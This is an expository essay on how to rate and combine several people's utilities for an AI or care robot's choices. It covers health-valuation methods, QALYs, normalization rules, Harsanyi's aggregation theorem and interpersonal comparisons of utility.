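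Harsanyi says that, for ethics, a person's utilities should reflect their informed preferences, those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, rather than their actual choices. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment, when medicine A is. Using informed preferences seems right for a patient who refuses a heart drug because he mistakes it for a sleeping pill. But these preferences are hypothetical, and Harsanyi concedes that nobody can observe them directly. Measuring utility with gambles was attractive partly because it starts from choices people actually make, and correcting those choices loses some of that advantage.

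### Three ways to value a state of health

Health economists have the most practice at turning people's judgements into numbers that decisions depend on. They use three main methods. The standard gamble came from economics, according to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*. George Torrance and colleagues developed the time trade-off as a simpler alternative. The visual analogue scale, a kind of rating scale, came from psychology. The table applies each method to chronic knee pain, with invented answers from one person.

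| Method | What the person does | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Marks the state on a line from 0 to 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Time trade-off | Says how many of ten years with the pain she would give up to spend the rest in full health | 2.5 years | 1 − 2.5/10 = 0.75 |
| Standard gamble | Says what risk of immediate death she would accept for a treatment that otherwise restores full health | 10 per cent | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |

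A person can give these three answers without contradicting herself. She gives up nothing by marking the line, so she can put the pain at 60 just to say that it is bad. Giving up years is a sacrifice, and she may especially want to live until her grandchildren are grown. Many people are reluctant to accept any risk of death, which raises standard gamble ratings.

Details of the procedure also limit the answers. *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease* describes a Hungarian survey in which patients chose from a list of answers between ten years and none, and the least time they could trade was six months. A patient who would have given up three months had to choose between values of 0.95 and 1.

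Patients in *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of two operations for cancer of the gullet, valued their own current health and seven possible states using both a rating scale and the standard gamble. The rating scale gave lower values for all eight states, and each difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). Under both methods, being free of disease came highest among the seven possible states and having a tumour that surgeons could not remove came lowest. The difference in values is still damaging for a formula that adds ratings, because the total depends on the size of each value.

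The pattern extends beyond cancer. Åström, Lwin and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation*, reviewed 308 articles published between 1991 and 2021. They note that different methods have given different values for the same state, and that the gap depends on how severe the state is, so adding a constant would not correct it. They also found that researchers labelled the ends of the rating scale in many ways. In 38 per cent of the articles it ran from the worst to the best imaginable health, and in 16 per cent from death to perfect health. A score of 20 means different things on these two scales, and the first does not specify where death falls.

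*Similar responses to EQ-5D-3L by two elicitation methods* reports some contrary evidence. In its experiment, the rating scale and the time trade-off gave similar values under specific conditions, and the paper suggests that the two may be intrinsically equivalent. They still diverged for a small number of states, and the experiment did not identify the effect of each condition. The results give some reason to think that part of the usual gap comes from how researchers run the tasks, but they do not justify mixing values from the two methods.

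Many health economists prefer the standard gamble and the time trade-off because they involve choices. Critics of the rating scale say that a method without risk or sacrifice does not measure utility, while its supporters reply that it is quicker, cheaper and easier to understand. I don't expect this dispute to produce a single correct method, because answers to each reflect something besides health. Standard gamble answers also reflect people's attitudes to risk, time trade-off answers their attitudes to time, and rating scale answers their habits in marking a line.

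If the nurse gives a rating by marking a point on a line and the patient gives one by choosing between gambles, some of the difference between their numbers will come from the methods rather than from disagreement about his care.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Despite these problems, health services use such values every day. To compare a drug that prolongs life with an operation that eases pain, they count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in any other state counts as the value of that state. Ten years with knee pain valued at 0.75 are worth 7.5 QALYs. An operation that raises the value to 0.95 for those ten years adds 2 QALYs, and so does a drug that gives someone two more years in full health. If the operation costs £10,000 and the drug £40,000, the operation costs £5,000 per QALY and the drug £20,000. A health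 service with a limited budget therefore has a reason to pay for the operation first.

The QALY calculation multiplies quality by time, much as Jeremy multiplies intensity by days, but its multiplication has better support. In the time trade-off, a person says how much time she would give up for better health, so her answer gives a rate of exchange between the two. Jeremy's user never states such a rate. The QALY calculation does assume that the rate is the same for any length of time, which isn't always true. Someone might tolerate constant nausea for a week but find ten years of it unbearable.

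Researchers often describe health across many illnesses with EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. One version has five levels for each, giving 3,125 possible states. Researchers ask a sample of people to value some of the states, then use a statistical model to estimate an average value for every state. This is probably the method in use that most resembles the formula Wallach and Allen suggested. It combines many people's ratings on a common scale, and its totals affect who gets treatment.

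The common scale depends on treating the distance from death to full health as the same for everyone. Jakubczyk (2022) objects in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* that nothing in people's answers justifies this. He imagines a society of two people, Rachel and Ross, who value the worst EQ-5D state. Rachel thinks ten years in full health followed by ten in that state would be no better than immediate death, which gives the state a value of −1. Ross thinks ten years in it would be as good as five in full health, which gives 0.5. The average is −0.25, so the state is officially worse than death in their society.

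Yet, measured from full health, Rachel thinks the state is twice as bad as death, and Ross thinks death is twice as bad as the state. Her answers outweigh his because they span a range of 2 and his span only 1. Jakubczyk proposes rescaling each person's answers so that the largest possible loss is 1. Rachel's losses are then 1 for the state and 0.5 for death, and Ross's are 0.5 and 1. The state and death therefore have the same average loss, 0.75. When he applied this to Polish data for the five-level questionnaire, the value of the worst state rose from −0.41 to −0.25 in a simple model, and from −0.45 to −0.11 in a model that allowed for the limits on people's answers.

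The change is large enough to alter which treatments look worthwhile, and it comes entirely from the scale, because nobody changed an answer. The usual rule treats Rachel's and Ross's losses from death as equal, while Jakubczyk's rule treats their largest losses as equal. He defends this assumption on moral grounds, as a fairer way to share influence over public decisions. It seems preferable on those grounds, but it doesn't measure how bad death is for Rachel compared with Ross.

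### Judging the machine or its designers

A source's moral verdict may also depend on whose conduct the designer asks about. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested this with an online experiment on 1,002 US adults in August 2025. All participants read about a runaway train that will hit a wall and kill the four miners aboard unless it is switched to a side rail, where it will kill another miner. Chen and Xie assigned each participant to judge either a repairman, a repair robot, the same robot with the added information that the company's engineers had programmed it, or the engineers themselves. Participants said whether switching the train (or, for the engineers, programming the robot to switch it) was permissible, and whether the person or robot should do it.

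| Whose conduct participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly. Their answers about what each should do differed by 5.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). Compared with the robot described without its programmers, support for switching the train was 10.4 points lower when the description mentioned them (p = 0.008) and 13.4 points lower when participants judged the engineers (p = 0.001). Compared with the repairman, support in these two cases was 4.8 and 7.8 points lower, but neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

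Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a terrible choice in an emergency but object when a programmer makes it a standing rule, or they may object to letting a machine make such decisions at all. Participants' written comments lend some support to the second explanation, though the researchers used a language model to classify them and treat that analysis as tentative. The experiment was also limited to one artificial dilemma and participants from one country, and it asked for yes or no, so it did not measure how strongly anyone felt. The effect is worth taking seriously, but only a minority of answers shifted, and a majority favoured switching the train in every version.

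Some participants also answered the two questions differently. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that the train should go to the side rail although this was impermissible, and 43 said that this was permissible but should not happen. A designer would therefore have recorded a different judgment for about one person in eight depending on which question she asked.

A shift of this size can change what a machine does. Suppose a mining company rates each action by the share of people who favour it, then adds a safety officer's rating with equal weight. The officer gives 0.3 to switching the train and 0.7 to leaving it. If the company asks people what the robot should do, switching scores 0.787 + 0.3 = 1.087 and leaving the train scores 0.213 + 0.7 = 0.913, so the robot switches it. If the company asks what the engineers should program the robot to do, switching scores 0.653 + 0.3 = 0.953 and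 leaving the train scores 0.347 + 0.7 = 1.047, so the robot leaves the train and the four miners die.

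## Putting ratings from different sources on one scale

The patient who refused his medicine rated the robot's four options out of 10, and the nurse rated them out of 100, so her ratings determined which option had the highest raw total. A designer can correct this by rescaling the ratings before adding them. But the several reasonable ways of rescaling lead the robot to three different actions, even in this small example.

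### Conclusions that survive rescaling

A conclusion drawn from ratings is meaningful only if it still holds after any permitted rescaling, which is a change to a source's numbers that loses no information. If each source's ratings form a separate interval scale, the designer may change the unit and zero of the patient's ratings independently of the nurse's. List (2002) applies this test to people's utilities in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* He calls two sets of utilities informationally equivalent when a permitted rescaling turns one into the other, and requires any rule for combining utilities to give equivalent sets the same ranking.

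The patient and the nurse rated four options: accepting the refusal (A), pressing him (B), asking again in an hour (C) and calling his son (D). The patient's ratings were 10, 0, 5 and 5, and the nurse's were 0, 100, 55 and 0. For the patient, C is halfway between B and A, and this stays true if his scale changes. On a scale from 7 to 37, he would have rated C at 22, which is still halfway. B has the highest total, but this depends on the scale he used. If he had rated the options out of 200 instead of 10, the totals would have been 200, 100, 155 and 100, and A would have won, although his preferences were the same.

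Some rules fail even when everyone's ratings share a unit. *Measure of Morality* (2025) gives the example of a rule that penalises inequality by multiplying total utility by one minus the standard deviation. It compares an outcome that gives five people 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 with one that gives each of them 0.1. The first scores about 1.29 and the second 0.5. Multiplying every utility by 10 changes only the unit, but the first outcome's score falls to about −6.2 and the second's rises to 5. The rule now ranks the second outcome higher, although it is worse for four people and better for nobody.

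### Weights and units do the same work

Suppose the designer multiplies the patient's raw ratings by a number k and leaves the nurse's unchanged. The totals are 10k for A, 100 for B, 5k + 55 for C and 5k for D. B wins if k is below 9, C wins if k is between 9 and 11, and A wins if k is above 11. D never wins, because A always scores twice as much as D.

The designer's reason for multiplying does not affect the totals. She might choose k = 10 because she thinks the patient's view deserves ten times the weight, or because she wants both sets of ratings out of 100. Either way, the totals are 100, 100, 105 and 50. Rescaling both sets to run from 0 to 1 gives 1, 1, 1.05 and 0.5, which are the same totals divided by 100.

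Multiplying both sources' ratings by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, so only the ratio between the multipliers matters. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses this fact when it represents people's priorities as weights on the components of an outcome. One can scale the weights to add up to 1, so that weights of 10 and 1 become 10/11 and 1/11.

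Normalization sets the ratio by a fixed rule instead of case by case. Range normalization treats the gap between best and worst options as equal across sources, and it does this by rescaling each source's ratings to run from 0 to 1. Variance normalization treats the spread of ratings as equal across sources. The designer divides each source's ratings by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from that source's mean. The patient's standard deviation is about 3.54 and the nurse's is about 41.9.

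| Method, with equal weights | A: accept | B: press | C: ask again | D: call son | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 10 | 100 | 60 | 5 | B |
| Range normalization | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.5 | C |
| Variance normalization | 2.83 | 2.39 | 2.73 | 1.41 | A |

Dividing by the standard deviations has the same effect as multiplying the patient's raw ratings by about 11.8, slightly more than the multiplier at which A overtakes C.

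### Range, variance and equal say

One advantage of range normalization is that it limits exaggeration. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that without normalization, someone can outweigh everyone else just by reporting enormous numbers. A nurse who rates options on a scale up to a million gains no extra influence once the designer has rescaled her ratings to run from 0 to 1.

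Economists have also derived this method from general principles. Relative utilitarianism, as they call it, takes each person's utilities, inferred from preferences over gambles, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 over all the alternatives, and adds them across people. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) lists three derivations, by Karni, Dhillon and Mertens, and Segal. Karni's uses a principle of impartiality to justify comparing one person's utilities with another's.

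Sen doubted in 1970 that the 0-to-1 scale was especially fair, because other scales are just as symmetrical. One could instead set each person's worst option to 0 and scale the rest so that the person's utilities sum to 1. For the care robot, this divides the patient's ratings by 20 and the nurse's by 155. The totals are then about 0.50, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.25, so the robot keeps pressing the patient. This rule looks as even-handed as the two that chose C and A.

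MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reply that some of these rules are better than others. They judge a rule by whether it gives equally weighted sources an equal say in the decision, and they apply this test to both people and moral theories. Sen's alternative does badly on it. Suppose one source thinks nine of ten options are equally good and the tenth is terrible, while another thinks one is excellent and the other nine are equally bad. These views are mirror images, but under Sen's rule the gap between the second source's best and worst options counts nine times as much as the first source's.

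Their objection to range normalization is that it favours sources who sort nearly everything into two levels. Suppose Ann and Ben rate ten possible outings for residents. Ann gives 1 to five of them and 0 to the rest. Ben gives 1 to his favourite, 0 to the one he hates, and about 0.5 to the other eight. Both use the full range, but when the choice is between two of Ben's middling outings, his ratings give almost no advantage to either, while Ann's often give one of them a full point's advantage. Variance normalization corrects for this by multiplying the differences between Ben's ratings by a little over two, relative to Ann's.

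The same authors offer two arguments for variance. A source who gives every option the same rating has no influence, so we can measure a source's influence by how far its ratings are from uniform. The uniform ratings closest to the patient's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. His own differ from these by 5, −5, 0 and 0, and if we treat the four differences as coordinates, the straight-line distance is √50, or about 7.1. The nurse's distance is about 83.8. The multiplier that makes the two distances equal is again about 11.8, because this distance is always proportional to the standard deviation.

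The argument depends on how one measures distance. If only the largest single difference counts, the distances are 5 and 50, the multiplier is 10, and the result is range normalization. If one adds up the differences without squaring them, the distances are 10 and 155, the multiplier is 15.5, and the robot accepts the refusal by a wide margin. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but concede that it is not obviously the right one.

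Their second argument comes from the study of elections, where a voter's power is the chance that her vote is decisive when nothing is known about how others will vote. They ask how much giving a source slightly more weight would improve the decision, on average, by that source's own ratings. Only variance normalization makes this improvement equal for every source. If they equalised only the chance of changing the decision, ignoring how much the change matters to the source, they would get a different rule, which makes the average gap between two options' ratings the same for every source. They favour variance normalization partly because it is the only method that both arguments support.

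This argument is good when the designer knows nothing about her sources. In a care home, though, she will usually know that nurses tend to agree with each other and that patients often do not. Three nurses with similar training can repeatedly outvote a patient, even though all four people's ratings have the same standard deviation.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) raises a different objection, that variance normalization can leave someone worse off for joining a compromise. Suppose the home's current practice is to ask patients again after an hour, which the nurse rates at 55. If she agrees to merge ratings and the designer normalizes by variance, the robot accepts the refusal, an outcome she rates at 0, so she might reasonably ask why she should take part.

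How serious these objections are depends on why a designer normalizes the ratings. She may believe that the patient's strongest preference is as strong as the nurse's. She may doubt this but want to limit the influence of people with extreme feelings. Or she may think there is no fact about whose preference is stronger and need a fair way to reach a decision. The arguments about equal say support the second and third purposes much better than the first because, like Jakubczyk's rescaling of health values, they concern a fair share of influence, not who has more at stake.

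The philosopher Daniel Hausman addressed the first purpose in a 1995 argument about the view that a person's welfare is just the satisfaction of her preferences. The argument is described here as it appears in *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that a language model wrote and Hausman reportedly called accurate. On this view of welfare, a utility marks only a position in a person's ranking. Someone at the bottom of her ranking has none of her preferences satisfied, so nobody can be worse off than she is, and likewise nobody can be better off than someone at the top of hers. If the rankings have a top and a bottom and their intervals are meaningful, then setting the top to 1 and the bottom to 0 is the only correct way to compare people, whether or not it is fair.

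Hausman's argument doesn't support stretching the ratings of the robot's four options, because his scale covers everything a person has conceived of, and the patient can conceive of things much worse than a persistent robot. Hausman also dislikes the argument's implication that people who are good at imagining bliss are worse off, because their actual lives sit lower on a longer scale. He concludes that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. A commenter on the forum adds that the rule would count a bacterium's rise from its worst to its best state as equal to a human's. Another replies that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

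In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Weintraub argues that Hausman fails to show that the 0-to-1 rule is the only way to compare preferences. She also questions his assumption that a theory of welfare is untenable unless it permits ethically acceptable comparisons between people, because that standard could also undermine other plausible theories. If she is right, range normalization is only one of several rules that seem fair.

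### Options that nobody ranks first

Neither the patient nor the nurse ranks calling the son (D) first. Asking again (C) is just as good for the patient and much better for the nurse, so the designer might delete D to simplify the list. The standard deviations then change to about 4.08 and 40.9, and the totals under variance normalization become 2.449 for A, 2.445 for B and 2.570 for C. The robot now asks again instead of accepting the refusal, even though the patient's and nurse's original ratings of A, B and C have not changed.

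Range normalization gives the same choice with or without D, but other changes to the list can change the choice. Suppose the designer adds option E, hiding the medicine in the patient's food. For the patient, being pressed is halfway between being left alone and E. On a new scale from 0 to 10, he gives 10 to A, 5 to B, 7.5 to C and D, and 0 to E. The nurse keeps her earlier ratings and gives E 60. The normalized totals for A through E are 1, 1.5, 1.3, 0.75 and 0.6, so the robot now keeps pressing him. Adding an option he detests has turned the decision against him, because being pressed is no longer at the bottom of his scale.

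Normalizing separately for each decision can also make the choices circular. Suppose a patient ranks a walk first, a bath second and a nap third; his nurse ranks the bath first, the nap second and the walk third; and his son ranks the nap first, the walk second and the bath third. If the robot considers only two activities at a time, range normalization gives each person's preferred activity 1 and the other 0. The walk then beats the bath, the bath beats the nap, and the nap beats the walk, each by two to one. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every method of this kind leads to such circles if applied separately to each decision.

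MacAskill and colleagues recommend setting the units once, across all possible decisions, with each set of options weighted by the probability of facing it. Deleting D from tonight's list would leave the units almost unchanged. The method also lets some decisions matter more to one source than to another. If the nurse feels strongly about missed heart drugs and hardly cares about bath times, she will have more influence over the drugs and less over the baths. This seems right, but it is hard to apply because the designer needs ratings for decisions that nobody has faced yet, and an estimate of how often each will come up. MacAskill and colleagues accept this difficulty because they are describing which choice is correct, not a procedure for finding it. A robot needs a procedure, so its designer would have to approximate, perhaps from a year of records at similar homes.

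Normalization doesn't stop people from lying to get their way either. Under variance normalization with all four original options, the robot chooses A, which the nurse rates at 0. If she falsely raises her rating of C from 55 to 70, C's total becomes about 3.01 against 2.83 for A, so the robot asks again, which she prefers. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that this problem is general. If a normalization has no dictator and always reaches an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, it will reward some lies and let some irrelevant options affect the result. The essay's author had worked on these methods with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and writes that in a certain sense the work failed.

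### Hibbard's "one person, one vote"

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, came to the same problem through the design of very powerful AI systems. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he describes a system that builds a detailed model of humanity and lets each modelled person explore a possible future and rate it between 0 and 1. The system averages these ratings over everyone and acts to bring about futures with high averages.

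Hibbard admits that "no rigorous basis exists for simply adding numerical utility values". He adds them anyway because he thinks it would be worse for the system to serve only one person, who would in effect be a dictator. He limits each person's values to between 0 and 1, which he compares to "one person, one vote" because nobody can add more than 1 to the sum. He also expects averaging over many people to smooth out inconsistencies in how individuals assign values.

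Hibbard's worry about dictatorship is a strong reason to combine people's values somehow, but it isn't a reason to prefer his method over others. Limiting everyone's values to the same range also doesn't give people equal influence. Someone who gives two futures 0.45 and 0.55 has a tenth as much influence over the choice between them as someone who gives them 0 and 1. Hibbard recognises the extreme case, in which a person who gives every future the same value has no effect. Averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, so if most people avoid the ends of a scale, a larger sample will not correct for it.

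Hibbard considers replacing the average with the lowest value that anyone gives, an approach from John Rawls's theory of justice. He rejects it because the system would then help only the least contented person, and one inconsolable person could keep the lowest value down whatever the system did. Hibbard also assigns 0 to anyone who has died, since removing the dead from the calculation could give the system a reason to let dissatisfied people die. Under the lowest-value rule, a single death would therefore fix the result at 0 permanently.

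He settles on a compromise in which the system passes each value through a curve that flattens towards the top and then averages the results. With the curve f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x², for example, raising someone from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to the sum, while raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065. This gives some priority to the dissatisfied without ignoring everyone else. Like any method that gives extra weight to the worse off, it requires levels of satisfaction to be comparable and measured in a common unit.

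### What each comparison makes possible

Sen developed a framework that shows which rules become available with each kind of comparison. He started from a theorem that Kenneth Arrow had published in 1951 about combining people's rankings of options into one overall ranking. Arrow's rule had to produce a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings, and it had to meet three further conditions:

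- if everyone prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y;
- the order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, which is the independence of irrelevant alternatives;
- nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail over everyone else's.

Arrow proved that no rule can do all this when there are three or more options. Sen replaced the rankings with utilities and applied the test of meaningfulness, which lets a rule use only the information that the permitted rescalings leave unchanged.

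| What one can compare between people | Permitted rescaling | A rule that meets Arrow's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and each person's ratings are ordinal | Any change that keeps each person's order | None |
| Nothing, though each person has an interval scale | A separate unit and zero for each person | None |
| Levels | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Choose the option whose worst-off person is best off |
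| Differences | One unit for everyone, separate zeros | Add the utilities |
| Levels and differences | One unit and one zero for everyone | Either of these |
| Only whether someone is above or below a shared zero | Any change that keeps each person's order and the zero | Choose the option with the fewest people below zero, with a fixed person's preference breaking ties |

The second row is perhaps surprising, because an interval scale contains much more information than a ranking. Independence makes the extra information useless here. To rank A against C, the designer may look only at the ratings of those two options. The patient gave them 10 and 5, but since his unit and zero are arbitrary, she could just as well write 1,000 and 999, or 1,000 and 0. The two ratings therefore show only that A is above C, which she already knew from his ranking. His scale adds information only when she brings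 in a third option, for instance that C is halfway between A and B, and under independence she can't use that. She is left with rankings for every pair, so Arrow's theorem applies again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports Sen's conclusion that we can make good use of information about the strength of preferences only if we can compare strengths between people.

The theorem doesn't rule out range and variance normalization, because they don't satisfy independence. Both set each person's unit using that person's ratings of all the options, not just the two being compared. If the nurse raises her rating of calling the son from 0 to 50, the robot under variance normalization switches from A to C, even though her ratings of A and C haven't changed.

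That may not be a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Gerry Mackie about the US presidential election of 2000. It seems right to ignore voters' views of Abraham Lincoln when deciding whether they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, but independence also rules out their views of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. A nurse's view of calling the son might similarly help to show how strongly she feels about the other options. But it is much harder to defend a robot that changes its action because somebody deleted an option it was never going to take.

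Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way out of Arrow's result is to use richer information about well-being, including comparisons between people. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proves that any general and interpersonally valid method of combining preferences over gambles must rely on a common unit, which can take only a few forms. The unit can be a fixed step that has the same value wherever a person starts, which leads to adding utilities. It can also change a person's distance from a reference outcome by a fixed proportion, which leads to adding the logarithms of utilities. Every other permitted unit mixes the two.

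### Changing places with someone else

If adding ratings requires a common unit, someone has to compare one person's gains with another's. Harsanyi thought we can do this by imagining ourselves in each person's place. To decide whether Ann or Ben should get the last headache tablet, the designer imagines having Ann's headache, with Ann's body, history and tastes, and then Ben's headache, with his. If the designer would want the tablet more in Ann's place, Ann would gain more from it. Harsanyi believed such judgments can be more than guesswork because the same psychological laws apply to everyone, so differences in people's preferences come from causes such as biology and upbringing.

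We compare different people's feelings all the time. In List's example, a cook drops Marmite pâté from the menu and makes chocolate crêpes, because one guest finds Marmite revolting and the guest who loves it will be only slightly disappointed. It would be odd to tell the cook that her reason was meaningless. Ng (1997) argues that economists went too far in avoiding such comparisons. He thinks they should rely on choices and preferences when these are enough, and compare people's feelings when the question requires it.

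The economist Lionel Robbins gave the classic argument against comparing utility between people. He wrote in 1932 that we cannot look into each other's minds and that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". Narens and Luce (1983) trace the usual form of the argument to William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist. Jevons imagined that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. He said we would never find out if it were more sensitive to everything in the same ratio, because the person would still weigh one pleasure against another as everyone else does.

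Imagining an exchange of places does not solve this problem. Even if the designer knows that a childhood in hospital left Ann with a dread of pain, and can predict Ann's choices perfectly, she still needs to know how Ann's dread compares with Ben's. Hausman objects that Harsanyi's psychological laws explain how people acquire their preferences, whereas a comparison requires laws that connect preferences with some impersonal measure of satisfaction, and we have no evidence for those. His objection applies to comparisons of preference satisfaction. If the comparison is between Ann's pain and Ben's, the designer has more evidence, such as their expressions or brain activity, though she must still assume that the same signs go with the same pain.

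According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Robbins held that one could still compare different people's satisfaction by assuming that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction in similar circumstances. He regarded this as an ethical assumption that economics could not establish. The essay opposes the whole idea and objects that even the phrase "equal capacity for satisfaction" is hard to make sense of.

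List accepts that evidence cannot settle comparisons of utility between people, but he thinks we can still make them. He compares the problem to translation, using an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. When a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" at the sight of a rabbit, the word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no observation of the speaker would decide between them. Yet people translate successfully, because long-standing conventions settle what the evidence leaves open. List thinks we can settle comparisons of utility in a similar way, either by assuming a fixed connection between utility and something observable or by giving certain situations the same moral significance for everyone. *Quantifying Inefficiency* describes a rule by Fleurbaey and Zuber that seems to be an example of the second approach. The rule sets people's units of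 utility so that a little extra is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line.

The designer could similarly ask Ann and Ben to rate two pains from 0, for no pain, to 10. Ann gives a stubbed toe 3 and her headache 6, and Ben gives both 4. If the designer assumes a stubbed toe hurts everyone equally, Ann's headache is twice as bad as Ben's, and Ann gets the tablet. But if stubbing a toe hurts Ben three times as much as it hurts Ann, Ben's headache is worse, and the designer couldn't tell from their ratings.

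## Adding the ratings, or combining them by another rule

Once the ratings are on one scale, the designer still needs a rule for combining them. Wallach and Allen's formula adds them, but the designer could also multiply them, use only the lowest rating, or count rankings. The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that anyone who accepts a few conditions on choices between gambles must use a weighted sum.

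### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three conditions:

- each source's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions;
- the robot's preferences satisfy them too;
- if every source is indifferent between two gambles, the robot is also indifferent (Pareto indifference).

If they hold, the robot's utility for any outcome x is

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

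where uᵢ(x) is source i's utility, wᵢ is a fixed weight and c is a constant that makes no difference to choices.

A small case shows why. Suppose one outcome is worst for both the patient and the nurse, with utilities of 0 and 0. Another is best for the patient and worst for the nurse (1 and 0), and a third is the reverse (0 and 1). Let the robot's values for these be 0, w₁ and w₂. A fourth outcome has a utility of 0.3 for the patient and 0.6 for the nurse. A gamble that gives the patient's best outcome with probability 0.3, the nurse's best with probability 0.6 and the worst with probability 0.1 has the same expected utilities. Both people are therefore indifferent between it and the fourth outcome, and the robot must be as well. The gamble is worth 0.3w₁ + 0.6w₂ to the robot, so the fourth outcome must be worth that too. If an outcome's two utilities add up to more than 1, the same argument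 works for a gamble that gives that outcome with probability 0.5 and the worst outcome otherwise.

The proof derives the sum without assuming that the robot should add anything. The sum follows because expected utility is itself a weighted sum and the robot must be indifferent between two options whenever all the sources are.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) prefers this weak condition because society might want to count a sociopath's preferences against an option. The condition can also rule out very little. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves the theorem using a table with a row for each person and a column for each option. If the rows differ enough, some weighted sum of them will reproduce any preferences the robot could have. With four options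 and four very different sources, knowing that the robot uses a weighted sum therefore tells us almost nothing about its preferences unless we also know something about the weights.

*Measure of Morality* gives a version of Harsanyi's theorem with stronger conditions. If the robot must prefer X to Y whenever at least one source does and no source prefers Y, every weight has to be positive. If swapping the sources' utilities must also make no difference, the weights have to be equal. But equal weights only help once the utilities share a unit. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out that one can absorb the weights into the utility functions and write Harsanyi's result as an unweighted sum. The theorem gives the designer a reason to add the utilities, but she needs some other basis for choosing the weights.

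### Tossing a coin for the last tablet

Suppose Ann and Ben have equally bad headaches and there is one tablet left. Giving it to Ann produces utilities of 1 for her and 0 for Ben, and giving it to Ben produces the reverse. With equal weights, the robot is indifferent. By the independence condition, it must then also be indifferent between giving the tablet to Ann and tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to imposing independence on choices like the robot's, arguing that the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. This isn't an objection to Pareto indifference, which doesn't apply here because Ann would rather have the tablet outright and Ben would rather toss.

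Broome has defended the reply that losing a fair toss and being passed over are different outcomes for Ben. Suppose each person rates losing a toss at 0.1 and being passed over at 0. The toss then has an expected total of 1.1, compared with 1 for giving Ann the tablet, so a robot that adds the ratings will toss the coin. This reply requires the sources to rate how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. But if people may redescribe outcomes whenever the sum gives an awkward answer, they can protect adding from almost any counterexample, and the conditions of the theorem then exclude very little.

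A robot that drops independence has a different problem. Suppose it prefers tossing a coin to giving Ann the tablet, and the coin lands in her favour. It now faces the same choice as before, so it should toss again. To stop, it has to take into account that Ben has already had his chance, by treating "Ann gets the tablet after a toss" as a different outcome from "Ann gets the tablet". Defenders of the sum proposed the same redescription. Diamond's case seems to me a good reason to include fairness in what the sources rate, but a weaker reason to stop adding the ratings.

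### What the sum is a sum of

Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. According to *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2016), they argued that even if Harsanyi showed that overall good is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, he did nothing to connect those utilities with well-being.

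Suppose each person's welfare is 2 to the power of her utility, so each extra unit of utility doubles her welfare. Outcome X gives two people utilities of 1 and 3, and outcome Y gives them 2 and 2. Both total 4, so a robot that adds utilities with equal weights is indifferent. The welfare levels are 2 and 8 in X, and 4 and 4 in Y. A utilitarian who adds welfare would prefer X, by 10 to 8. Multiplying welfare would give 16 for both outcomes, so the robot's choices fit adding utilities and multiplying welfare equally well. The theorem does not determine which description is right.

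Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" ever had a precise enough meaning for this objection. If our use of the word does not settle which of several quantities it refers to, Harsanyi has not missed any further fact, and his defence of utilitarianism goes as far as anyone could coherently ask. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but still finds their answer inadequate on normative grounds.

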